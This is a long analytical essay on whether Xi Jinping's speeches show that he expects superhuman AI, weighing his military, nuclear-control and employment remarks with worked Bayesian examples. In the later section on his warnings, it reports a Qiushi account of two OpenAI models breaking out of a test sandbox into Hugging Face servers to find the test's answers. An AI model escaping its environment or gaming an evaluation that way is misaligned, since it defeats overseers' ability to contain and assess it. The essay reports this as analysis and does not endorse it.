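All the AI applications in Xi's military speeches could work with AI well below human level. Drones need to navigate, recognize objects and perhaps coordinate with each other. A network that links the armed services needs software to sort large amounts of data and show commanders the important parts. Such systems could determine who wins a war, but people would still choose its aims and, in most cases, its plans.

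Some Chinese military writers go much further. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described their ideas in *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security. Some of them expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human thought. One army researcher thought commanders would then have to hand much of their decision-making to machines.

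This is the strongest reason to think Xi's phrases refer to more than drones. He chairs the commission that runs the armed forces, so he or his staff have probably come across the idea. These writers also use his term "intelligent warfare", and a drafter who had read them could have chosen it for the meaning they give it.

A battlefield singularity doesn't require superhuman AI, because machines can be too fast for people at a narrow set of tasks without being more intelligent than they are. Superhuman AI would also have to be able to judge whether a war was worth fighting. Some warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, even though the guns have no understanding of war.

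The doctrine goes further than Xi's own words in another way. The writers Kania describes discuss what happens when people can no longer keep up, but Xi never raises the problem in his published speeches to the military. He may leave such theory to his officers, or he may consider it premature. Their forecasts are evidence about a debate inside the Chinese military, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to Xi.

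### Human control of nuclear weapons

The use of nuclear weapons is the decision that Xi has most clearly said machines should not make. After he met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) said that both leaders saw a need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." It added that they stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner."

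That wording is the White House's summary of a joint position, not a quotation from Xi. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made the statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes it as the first time China had said this at all.

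The agreement doesn't commit Xi to much. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still watch for incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a leader whether to fire. A leader with a few minutes to act and only a machine's assessment to go on would formally be in control but might do whatever the machine recommended. The published wording doesn't define human control or provide for inspections. The sentence on prudence implies that both countries will go on developing military AI.

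It also reveals little about how capable he expects AI to become. A leader who feared a superintelligence would want to keep it away from nuclear weapons, but so would one who thought AI makes too many mistakes. Even a simple machine can be dangerous in that role. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a largely automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, without anything like modern AI. Xi has another reason to agree, because he commands China's armed forces and a machine that could launch nuclear weapons would take that decision away from him.

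Sullivan said the agreement didn't come from a fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, which suggests that neither side expected the promise to be difficult. Still, the agreement shows that Xi is publicly unwilling to trust at least one decision to a machine.

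### Has he repeated it?

Xi could have repeated the promise on 19 November 2026, when he met Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration, the three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one (核战争打不赢也打不得), and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The four-point text doesn't mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) calls the declaration symbolic and says it sets no timetable for the dialogue.

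Xi and Trump did discuss AI separately that day, and the accounts of their talks are broader than the 2024 wording.

| Statement | Source of the wording | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | White House | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Xi to Trump, November 2026 | Xinhua | AI technology in general |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Military decisions that involve AI |
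| Xi, Putin and Trump, November 2026 | Joint declaration | No mention of AI |

Bessent gave two versions of the military agreement in one interview, which AsiaOne quotes. In the first, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The difference matters for the unmanned forces that Xi wants, because a drone that picked out and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second.

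The evidence for the military promise is Bessent's statement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. In September 2026, the two countries took the more practical step of agreeing to speed up work on military crisis communications alongside the channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

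If Bessent's stricter version is accurate, Xi has accepted a limit that would force him to choose between the human control he asks for in diplomacy and some of the advantages he wants from intelligentization. Unmanned forces are most useful when an enemy jams their signals, but a drone without a signal can't get a person's approval for its next move. Xi's published military speeches don't address the choice between human control and these advantages.

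## How large an effect on the economy and on jobs does he expect?

If Xi thought machines would soon do most human work, he would have an urgent problem even if none of them got out of control. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people live on wages, and the Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on steady work and rising incomes. His remarks on the economy are therefore a useful check on what he expects AI to be able to do, and perhaps a better one than his warnings about AI, because he often talks about jobs without having AI in mind.

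### What he would say if he expected machines to do most work

A leader who expected another steam engine and one who expected human-level AI would differ on several subjects.

| Subject | Another steam engine | Machines that do most human work |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost jobs** | Workers need retraining and help moving to new industries | Many people may never find comparable work |
| **Income** | Wages support most people, and benefits cover the gaps | People need an income that doesn't depend on a job |
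| **Education** | Schools should teach what employers now want | Nobody knows which skills will keep their value |
| **Falling population** | A shortage of workers threatens growth | A shortage of workers matters much less |
| **Public order** | Lay-offs may cause unrest in some places | Mass unemployment could threaten the Party's rule |

Talk of lost jobs would be only weak evidence that he expects human-level AI, because much simpler machines can replace people. Robots at a Beijing sorting centre run by the retailer JD.com have taken over 90 percent of the manual work, according to *创新谈丨AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (Yuan, 2026), a commentary in a state science newspaper. Silence about jobs could be stronger evidence that he does not expect human-level AI soon, because a leader who did could hardly avoid worrying about unemployment.

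### The speech of 20 January 2026

In January 2026, Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial officials about the five-year plan that runs to 2030. He told them to watch for changes in a few key factors that shape China's situation, and gave two examples.

The first example was the technological revolution led by AI. In the *Qiushi* text, Xi says it is creating new ways of producing, living, learning and working, and that officials have to get better at using its opportunities and avoiding its "potential hidden dangers". The second example was China's population, which has begun to shrink. He mentions low birth rates, ageing, and the contrast between regions gaining people and regions losing them.

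Xi names AI alongside population decline, which will affect schools, pensions and housing throughout the country for decades. This suggests that he expects AI's effects to be similarly broad, beyond those of a useful industrial tool. But population decline is slow and fairly predictable, and he responds to it by adjusting existing policies. He doesn't suggest that either change will transform the economy within a few years.

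He also says that these factors are "closely linked" (紧密关联), without explaining how. He may have meant that machines can do the work of retirees when there is nobody to replace them. If so, he could expect AI to take over a great many jobs and still not expect mass unemployment. Or he may have meant something more ordinary, such as the need to plan schools for fewer children who will learn in new ways.

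The phrase "new ways of working" implies that people will still work, as they did after the earlier revolutions that Xi compared AI to in Shanghai.

Xi doesn't mention employment in the *Qiushi* text of the January speech. In a passage on keeping society in order, he calls for Party leadership, the rule of law and stronger grassroots organizations, and doesn't mention technology. The only people he describes as unable to keep up with rapid change are officials. He says some of them suffer from "ability panic" (本领恐慌) and tells them to study, starting with the Party's own theory.

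CCTV's same-day readout, *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), is vaguer. It lists the international situation and the technological revolution as the key factors, without naming AI or population decline. *Qiushi*'s editors, who apparently cut or reworded the "epoch-making" line, could also have cut a remark about jobs.

### Warnings against building too much

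In the same speech, Xi said that officials developing "new quality productive forces" must not all rush in together or recklessly follow trends (不能一哄而上、跟风冒进). On infrastructure, he told them to work out what they would get for their money, and neither to ignore gaps nor to build so far ahead of need that they waste resources (过于超前、造成浪费).

Tom's Hardware interpreted the line about rushing in as a warning against an AI spending race, and noted that China already had idle data centres. This is reasonable, because AI is the most prominent of the new productive forces and data centres are infrastructure. But neither sentence names AI, and both could apply equally to surplus battery factories or unused airports.

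Xi was reportedly more direct in July 2025, at a conference on China's cities. News reports at the time said he asked whether every province really had to choose AI and computing power as industries to develop. Qiushi (2026) published the speech the following January, five days before he addressed the provincial leaders, but the published text does not include the question. The text has no note marking it as an excerpt, unlike several others the journal printed around that time.

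In the published version, Xi makes the same point in general terms, telling cities to build on their own strengths and avoid competing to do the same things (不搞同质化竞争). He asks them to use digital and intelligent technology to run public services, but doesn't mention AI by name. The question about provinces is therefore probably his.

If he did ask it, he thought local governments could spend too much on AI. A leader who expected machines to replace most workers by 2030 would have less reason to worry about surplus computing power, because almost any amount would soon be useful. But even such a leader might prefer a few very large data centres to dozens of small, half-empty ones. The warnings are therefore slight evidence against the highest expectations, and better evidence that Xi doesn't trust local officials to spend public money wisely on a fashionable technology.

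### The study session on employment

On 27 May 2024, eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo held a study session on employment. Xinhua's *Xi stresses promoting high-quality, sufficient employment* (2024) names the lecturer as Mo Rong, head of the Chinese Academy of Labor and Social Security. *Qiushi* printed the main part of Xi's speech that autumn, so the record of this speech is fuller than that of either of his Politburo speeches on AI.

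*Advancing High-Quality and Full Employment* (Xi, 2025) does not mention AI. Xi comes closest when he lists "digital transformation of the economy" last among the trends that are increasingly affecting employment, after low birth rates, ageing and regional differences in population. In the official English version, he calls the mismatch between the supply of workers and the demand for them China's primary employment challenge.

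A mismatch means that jobs exist but the people looking for work lack the right skills, live in the wrong place or don't want those jobs. Xi therefore proposes changing what universities teach, expanding vocational education and training people throughout their lives. He also wants to know why some industries have serious labour shortages, and suggests dealing with "work that nobody does" (有活没人干) to help "people who have no work" (有人没活干). These measures wouldn't help much if machines could do the unfilled jobs too.

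Xi's view of income is even harder to reconcile with an expectation of human-level AI. He tells the Politburo that people should create a happy life through their own hard work. In the Chinese text, he adds that they must not "gain without labour" or sit back and enjoy what others produce (不能不劳而获、坐享其成). In an economy where machines did most of the work, many people would have to live roughly that way. A leader who expected such an economy soon might still praise hard work out of habit, but he would create problems for himself later by condemning people who live without working.

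The speech does include some measures that would make sense if automation destroyed some jobs and created others. Xi wants officials to assess how major policies and projects affect employment, to develop new occupations and to build an "employment-friendly development model" (就业友好型发展方式). He also asks for better insurance for people in flexible jobs, such as couriers, and action against illegal lay-offs.

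Xi also gave the speech in May 2024, when AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves were unreliable. Much of the evidence that AI was replacing office workers in China came later, and he could have changed his mind about jobs since.

### Still apart in 2025 and 2026

His later speeches don't show such a change. On 10 December 2025 he set out eight economic tasks for the coming year at the Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's annual meeting on the economy. The second task, on innovation, includes expanding "AI Plus", the campaign to spread AI through every industry, and improving AI governance. Xi doesn't connect it to the seventh task, which covers jobs. In the part of the speech that *Qiushi* printed, that task calls for stable employment for graduates and migrant workers, more training, and social insurance for people in flexible jobs.

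The eighth task is to contain risks in key areas, and it covers property, local government debt and small banks. Officials had to act on these risks within a year, so a more distant threat to employment might not have belonged there. Seven weeks later, though, Xi discussed longer-term dangers in his speech to the Politburo on future industries. Unemployment is not among the new types of risk he lists in the *Qiushi* text.

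Two days before Xi's Shanghai keynote, MLex's *China's AI push is running into employment reality* (2026) described a contradiction in Beijing's wish both to embrace a technology that replaces workers and to protect employment as a pillar of social stability. Xi didn't address this conflict in the keynote. He called AI an accelerator for moving to new sources of growth and hoped that "all sectors and businesses" would benefit. He valued the core of China's "smart economy" at a trillion yuan or more, which is under 1 percent of the national economy, but didn't forecast how much AI would speed up overall growth.

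Three days later, the *People's Daily* published an article on AI and job creation. It opens with two quotations from Xi, both from the 2024 speech on employment, which doesn't mention AI. A writer for the Party's newspaper would normally quote Xi's most relevant remarks, so he had probably made no well-known remark on AI and jobs.

Xi's clearest known remarks on the subject date from 2018, when he named employment among the areas where AI raised new problems and apparently told the Politburo that AI could change the structure of employment. Such a change means that people move between kinds of work, but not necessarily that there is less work overall.

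### What the ministries say instead

Other Chinese officials and state publications have been much more open about lost jobs. In November 2025, a researcher at a government think tank wrote in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, that AI's effect on jobs was "real and substantial", Geopolitechs reports. The researcher warned that generative AI would increasingly replace mental labour, threatening white-collar jobs too. The newspaper also discussed legislation to manage the problem, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*.

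On 27 January 2026, a week after Xi spoke to the provincial leaders, the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment. *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026) reports that urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 2025. In March the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, spoke mainly about using AI to create jobs. She also promised more support for industries that employ many people, such as construction and catering (China Daily, 2026).

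By October the government had an initiative to boost employment as AI advances, and a set of guidelines. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that China had recognized 72 new occupations in five years, including AI trainer, and added 11 more in 2026. A separate five-year employment plan calls for creating jobs through AI.

The guidelines come from the cabinet's General Office. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks. They include:

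- reducing the number of people who lose their jobs because of AI
- assessing the risk to employment when organizations adopt it
- monitoring these risks and giving early warning of them
- helping workers move to new jobs
- adapting the way income is distributed to advances in AI

The guidelines' Chinese title includes the phrase "employment-friendly development model", which Xi used in 2024 without mentioning AI. The drafters were fitting AI into his existing jobs policy, as we would expect if he hadn't given them a newer one.

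According to Yuan, the guidelines also encourage companies to try a "buffer period" for people who are about to lose their jobs, and to give AI dangerous, repetitive or unpopular work first. Yuan writes that the aim is to let workers respond earlier, and that the government doesn't want to slow the technology down. Yuan cites a Tsinghua University report that puts the "replacement rate" at 92 percent for legal document assistants and 87 percent for junior programmers, but doesn't explain what the rate measures. Yuan compares AI to the train that replaced the horse-drawn carriage, and expects competition between people who can use AI and people who can't.

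So even the officials and commentators who discuss lost jobs openly tend to expect new ones to appear, as they did after earlier industrial revolutions. The task on income distribution could go further if it means supporting people whose labour no longer earns a living, but it might mean only higher pay for skilled workers or better insurance for couriers. Xinhua's summary doesn't specify. Xi presumably accepts the guidelines, but they are the government's words.

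### Disbelief or caution?

Xi may say nothing about mass unemployment because he doesn't expect it. He may also expect it and prefer not to alarm people.

He has good reasons for caution. Lawfare reports that youth unemployment reached a record 18.9 percent in August 2025 and was still 16.9 percent the following March, while a 2025 central bank survey found confidence about employment at a record low. AI is only one possible cause, but some industries have shrunk. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt* cites Chinese media reports that the number of live-action short dramas made for phones fell by about 75 percent in a year as producers turned to AI. If Xi said publicly that many more jobs would disappear, students might doubt that their degrees were worth finishing, and local officials might resist AI projects.

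Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, says in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that spreading AI seems to be a higher priority for now than dealing with job losses in advance. She adds that the government's positive tone leaves it room to respond later. If she is right, Xi might not have a firm view of how many jobs AI will destroy, and might see no need to form one yet.

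Caution doesn't explain everything, because job losses from AI aren't a taboo subject. The Party School's newspaper and the cabinet have both written about them. Xi could be leaving the bad news to ministries, as leaders often do. But he gave employment its own Politburo session, and in April 2025 he told the country that AI brought unprecedented risks.

Caution explains what he leaves out, but not why he treats labour shortages as a problem to solve or wants more births. In December 2025 he asked officials to promote positive attitudes to marriage and childbearing and to stabilize the number of newborns. A child born in 2026 will start work in the 2040s. A leader who expected machines to do most human work by then would have one less reason to want more children, although he might still want them as consumers, soldiers or carers for their parents.

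Xi's silence about mass unemployment is therefore weak evidence that he doesn't expect human-level AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader who expected human-level AI would stay silent 60 percent of the time, for political reasons, and that a leader who didn't expect it would stay silent 90 percent of the time. A reader who initially saw a 20 percent chance that Xi expects it should then lower that to about 14 percent. His remarks about hard work, labour shortages and births justify lowering it slightly further.

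Most of his economic speeches since late 2025 are about the coming year or the plan that ends in 2030. A leader who expected human-level AI in 2040 could make the same speeches about training and stable jobs, because graduates and migrant workers would still need work until then.

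## Do his warnings imply that he anticipates superhuman systems?

Xi's economic speeches are consistent with him expecting people to keep working, so the case that he expects superhuman AI rests mainly on his warnings. The warnings make that expectation somewhat more likely but don't imply it. He could have given every one of them while expecting only powerful and unreliable software, and officials had used most of the wording before he did.

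### The case that they do

Since April 2025 Xi has said that AI brings unprecedented risks, asked what to do when machines begin to think, called for measures against loss of control, and insisted that AI always stay under human control. A single assumption, that his advisers have told him to expect machines more capable than people, would account for all four remarks. It would also explain why he thinks control might not last by itself, a concern leaders don't usually express about technology such as the power grid. More modest explanations are possible, but each covers only one remark. The risks might be new kinds of fraud, the question might be rhetoric for a conference audience, loss of control might mean a faulty agent, and "always" might be padding.

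His language has also grown more concerned over time. In 2018 he asked for controllable AI, in 2025 he called its risks unprecedented, and in July 2026 he said that precautions had to keep up with its progress. If his expectations of AI were rising, his language would probably have changed in roughly this way.

His drafters knew the extreme scenarios too. He apparently quoted Stephen Hawking to the Politburo in 2018, and the Shanghai keynote shares its wording with a government framework that mentions threats to human survival. In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Scott Singer suggests that Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" also traces back to texts like the 2024 Venice Statement, which came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety. But Xi had already used the phrase in 2020, when he promised to make Chinese Covid-19 vaccines a global public good, so it need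 not have come from AI scientists.

Party writers have since put his questions next to extreme scenarios. A week after the keynote, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026). It describes how two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking skills, broke out of an isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for material about the test. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teachers' desks for the answers. The article then describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal, before quoting Xi's four questions.

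Qing Yuan's November article in *Qiushi*, which warned of an "intelligence explosion", went further, saying that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). It quotes the keynote several times, but not in support of that claim.

However, Zhong's main example doesn't require a superhuman machine. The OpenAI models already existed, and by Zhong's account they bore no malice and were only trying to finish a task. A leader could expect many more incidents like this one without expecting machines to exceed the best humans across most tasks. An equally simple explanation of the four remarks is that Xi thinks AI will increasingly act by itself, faster than officials can write rules for it. This explains the question about algorithms in decision-making better than an expectation of superintelligence does, and it explains the word "always" about as well.

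### The case that they don't

His oldest formula, "safe, reliable and controllable", dates from a 2017 government plan, and his calls for monitoring and early warning resemble what he says about epidemics. If he used much the same words when AI was used mostly to recognize faces, we can't infer much from them about what he expects now.

He also calls AI a tool, which is close to Party doctrine. Yang Jianlei, in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay in a Party magazine, writes that the AI people really want is not another "mind" (心智) independent of humans, and that AI's ultimate place is as a new "production tool" (生产工具). Marxist theory uses production tools to measure how advanced an economy is. Yet Yang also writes that AI far exceeds humans (远超人类) at recognizing patterns, and describes machines changing from passive tools into agents that perceive and decide. Used this way, "tool" could describe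 a machine that beats people at nearly everything, so Xi's use of the word is very weak evidence that he has low expectations.

His comparison of AI with steam and electricity is slightly better evidence that he doesn't anticipate superhuman systems, since a leader who did might find it inadequate. But it doesn't rule out drastic expectations. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with government officials, also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution in *China's AI Strategy* (September 2025). Di expects AI to destroy jobs, whereas earlier machines mostly moved them, and thinks employment may become a privilege. But he also thinks the "singularity" that Americans hope for may never arrive, and likens Chinese AI to a skilled old craftsman, not an all-knowing immortal.

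Xi's emphasis on applications is the best evidence that he does not anticipate superhuman systems, because it directs money and staff. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI, and the headline of the readout included an instruction to officials to concentrate on applications. He has never publicly set a goal of building a machine that matches or outperforms people.

A more recent official explanation of his warnings appeared in the *People's Daily* on 1 December 2026. Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) quotes the keynote's passage on risk and first lists invented answers, data abuse and deepfakes. It then names loss of control, alongside malicious misuse, as a possible cause of harm to public safety and ethics. Zhang wants high-risk systems to have closer monitoring, auditable records, and people ready to step in as a last resort (人工兜底). These are sensible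 precautions for a faulty product, but they would do little against a machine that could outwit its auditors.

Zhang heads a provincial academy of social sciences and may know no more about Xi's private views than foreign analysts do. Only two weeks earlier, *Qiushi* had printed Qing Yuan's warning about human survival in an article on the same speech. Officials have evidently not settled on one reading of the speech, or don't feel they need to.

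### Whose words do the analysts rely on?

Most outside specialists have addressed a related question, whether China is trying to build AGI. The answer wouldn't settle what Xi expects, because governments fund research on things they doubt will arrive soon, and a leader can expect a technology without racing to build it. AGI is also a less demanding standard than superhuman AI.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the clearest case that China is pursuing AGI. It calls AGI a "top-priority project" and describes Xi's April 2025 speech as "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon."

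More analysts take the opposite view. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy* for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that China is racing to spread AI through its economy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a US–China race to AGI powerful but misleading. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that China is "obsessed with state control and adoption." ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic, sides with the Skeptic, finding no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon.

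Some commentators take positions in between. In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Johanna Costigan argues that Beijing would rather promote AGI and look for new ways to govern it than block it for fear of an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence. Rebecca Arcesati, introducing Di's essay, writes that China's leaders "so far" seem to favour practical uses, but also credits Xi with a "messianic belief that AI can fix all the country's problems". *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, likewise portrays Xi as wanting AI to rescue the economy and transform the army, and the Party's need for control as an obstacle. Despite the title, the article doesn't say that Xi expects machines to improve themselves or overtake people.

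These pieces draw on Xi's own words to very different degrees.

| Source | Xi's words | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamestown Foundation | Readouts of October 2018 and April 2025 | State Council plans, local schemes, research institutes, Alibaba |
| Rinehart | Readout of April 2025 | An account of the 2024 session of the legislature |
| ChinaTalk | A remark from 2018 | Party media, budgets, chips, companies, investors |
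| The Strategist | Two speeches and a letter from 2024 | Regulations, military writers, a job-loss estimate |
| DigiChina's 2025 forum | Readout of April 2025 | Earlier Party texts, regulations, Party media |

The Jamestown article makes a thin case about Xi himself. It concedes that he didn't use the term AGI in 2018, but says his speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". It bases this on the government's 2017 AI plan, which included theory for "general artificial intelligence" among the many research topics of "new-generation AI". This reasoning assumes that an official who repeats the plan's name endorses everything in it. Some of the later evidence has a similar problem. Jamestown takes a June 2025 industry ministry meeting on 通用大模型 as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but the term means general-purpose large models, as opposed to models for particular industries.

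The article is more persuasive about institutes and companies. A Beijing institute founded in 2020 with government backing aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The newer five-year plan of March 2026 also supports Jamestown. It includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. A participant in the online discussion *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan* objects that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The plan is also a collective text, and 通用人工智能 can mean general-purpose AI as well as AGI.

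It is hard to infer Xi's own views from any of this. Even people who build AI in China may not expect superhuman systems; jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Scientists often make stronger claims. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, includes a warning that AI may in the long term replace humanity and cause its extinction. The warning shows that the idea circulates in China, but not that Xi accepts it.

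Rinehart stays closer to Xi's words but quotes them selectively. The three quoted passages cover data and industry, international cooperation, and policy support. Rinehart omits the paragraphs on unprecedented risks and on breakthroughs in basic theory, which someone arguing that Xi expects more from AI would cite first.

Rinehart also reports a better argument, from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University. Krejsa said at a public event that if Xi listened to what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy, he ought to find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable", and asked why it hadn't destabilized relations more. One answer is that Xi doesn't believe the laboratories. This argument is based on conduct, so it doesn't depend on how to read a set phrase. It isn't conclusive, since Xi may have believed them and thought that China would catch up in time.

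The contributors to the 2025 forum mostly worked from one readout. Helen Toner and Kristy Loke saw little or no interest in AGI in the text, while Singer saw unusually strong concern about risk. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou called it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the session covered the risks of the most advanced systems. They noted that Chinese standards bodies and security experts increasingly mention existential threats. Costigan relied partly on a *People's Daily* article that used "paradigm shift" in three different ways, including a claim about redefining "the boundaries of human wisdom". That article shows how Party media talk about AI, but it is only indirect evidence of what Xi expects.

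The Strategist draws on more of Xi's speeches and letters than the others do. Its strongest quotation comes from a June 2024 letter to an AI exposition, in which he expected AI to have a "profound impact" on the world's economies and societies and on human progress. But he had already predicted major and far-reaching effects in a similar letter in May 2019.

### A worked example with invented numbers

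Some of this disagreement comes from treating a dramatic phrase as strong evidence. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows why it may not be.

If 200 of 1,000 leaders in Xi's position expected superhuman AI, a reader would, before hearing Xi speak, put the chance that he expects it at 20 percent.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in Xi's position expect superhuman systems, and that he uses a phrase that 90 percent of these believers and 80 percent of the others would use. That makes 180 believers and 640 others, so the chance that he is a believer is 180 out of 820, or about 22 percent, compared with 20 percent before he used the phrase. The phrase may sound alarming, but it barely changes the estimate because most people in his position would use it whether or not they expected such systems.

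Suppose instead that 70 percent of the believers and only 35 percent of the others would use the phrase. Then 140 believers and 280 others use it, and the chance rises to 140 out of 420, or about 33 percent. Fewer believers use this phrase than the first one, yet it is much better evidence, because a believer is twice as likely as anyone else to use it.

The same calculation applies to remarks that suggest Xi does not anticipate superhuman systems. If 70 percent of people who anticipate such systems would compare AI with steam and electricity, and 85 percent of people who don't would do so, the comparison lowers the chance that Xi anticipates them from 20 percent to about 17 percent.

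The starting estimate matters as much as the phrases, so two analysts could agree about every sentence Xi has spoken and still disagree about what he expects. Someone who began at 5 percent would still be below 10 percent after hearing the second phrase, while someone who began at 50 percent would reach 67 percent.

The effects of several such phrases can be multiplied only if the phrases are independent, meaning that among leaders with the same expectations, those who use one are no more likely to use another. If four phrases were independent and believers were twice as likely as other leaders to use each, believers would be sixteen times as likely to use all four. Hearing all four from a leader would then raise the probability that he is a believer from 20 percent to 80 percent.

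Xi's phrases aren't independent pieces of evidence, because the same offices draft his speeches from a shared stock of approved wording. Four expressions from the Shanghai keynote appear together in one principle of the AI Safety Governance Framework, so a drafter who consulted that principle for one of them would have found the other three there. Suppose that "always under human control" has raised the chance that Xi expects superhuman systems to 33 percent. Among leaders who have used that phrase, perhaps 90 percent of those who expect such systems and 85 percent of those who don't would also mention loss of control. The second phrase then raises the chance only to about 35 percent.

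Repeated warnings add even less, so when Xi asked Trump for human control in September 2026 and again in November, the second request added barely any evidence. The remarks that point the other way deserve less weight for the same reason, because calling AI a tool, comparing it with steam and stressing its applications are stock themes too.

### The phrases in order of weight

Of Xi's warnings, "loss of control" (17 July 2026) is the strongest evidence that he anticipates superhuman systems. He already had a milder approved word, "controllable", but in a public speech he also used this stronger term, in a sentence about how fast AI is advancing. A leader who thought of AI as factory software would have had little reason to do that, but one who worried about unreliable agents would have had a good reason. Xi had also used the term that January about future technologies in general. The warning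 is therefore probably weaker evidence than the 70-and-35 phrase, though it comes closer than anything else he is known to have said about AI in his own words.

Xi's demand for permanent human control adds only a little to his warning, since he made the two together. The demand may not be entirely about machines. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Arcesati notes that an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the keynote points to a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. Someone who let an ordinary chatbot make all their decisions would have lost control in that sense.

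On 17 July 2026, Xi asked how people should get along with thinking machines. A leader who expected superhuman AI would be somewhat more likely to ask this than one who didn't. But Xi uses the word "thinking" loosely, and applied it to robots as early as 2014. Qing Yuan's article also shows that the phrase can be used without any claim about intelligence. It repeats Xi's clause about machines beginning to think at the start of a passage on how rich and developing countries weigh individual rights against the public interest. The warning about human survival is in a different paragraph.

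Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks" in April 2025 resembles the 90-and-80 phrase. China's leaders had not said this about AI before, so it is some evidence that he anticipates superhuman systems. But Xi uses "unprecedented" freely about other things, and a leader who expected only mass fraud and unreliable chatbots could easily say the same about AI.

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", which Xi has used since 2018, is almost no evidence about whether he anticipates superhuman systems. Officials expect to find it in any major speech on AI, whatever the speaker thinks. It would become informative only if Xi changed it or stopped using it.

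### Would he hide such a belief?

The absence of superintelligence from Xi's speeches does not rule out that he expects it, because a leader who did might well keep quiet. Saying so publicly could frighten workers, encourage the United States to move faster, or draw attention to what Chinese laboratories were attempting.

The objection is right, but it only shows that his silence shouldn't count against the belief. If believers would stay silent exactly as often as everyone else, his silence leaves the estimate at 20 percent rather than raising it.

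The objection also conflicts with the argument that his warnings reveal high expectations. Someone trying to conceal a fear of superhuman machines would hardly ask a conference how to get along with machines that think, or warn it about losing control; he would use duller words. If the claim is instead that Xi conceals the belief but lets hints slip, then both dull and dramatic words would fit the theory, and no speech could count against it.

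Party media in China also discuss superhuman AI. Zhong's article on *Qiushi*'s website reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI gets completely out of control and Elon Musk's prediction that AI may surpass human intelligence by 2030, along with the scientist Yann LeCun's dissent. In February 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about the dangers of superintelligence. An English version appeared as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a subtitle that begins "Better slow". Party editors would be unlikely to print such things if the leadership wanted to keep the public from thinking about them. Xi's silence is therefore slight evidence that he doesn't anticipate superhuman systems. The evidence is only slight because his words commit the Party in a way that a scientist's don't, and he may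 be content to let others raise the subject.

The Foreign Ministry responded politely to Trump's term "super intelligence" without adopting it. That response doesn't indicate whether Xi expects superintelligence, because a leader concealing that belief and a leader who thought the term was silly would both have wanted the ministry to respond this way.

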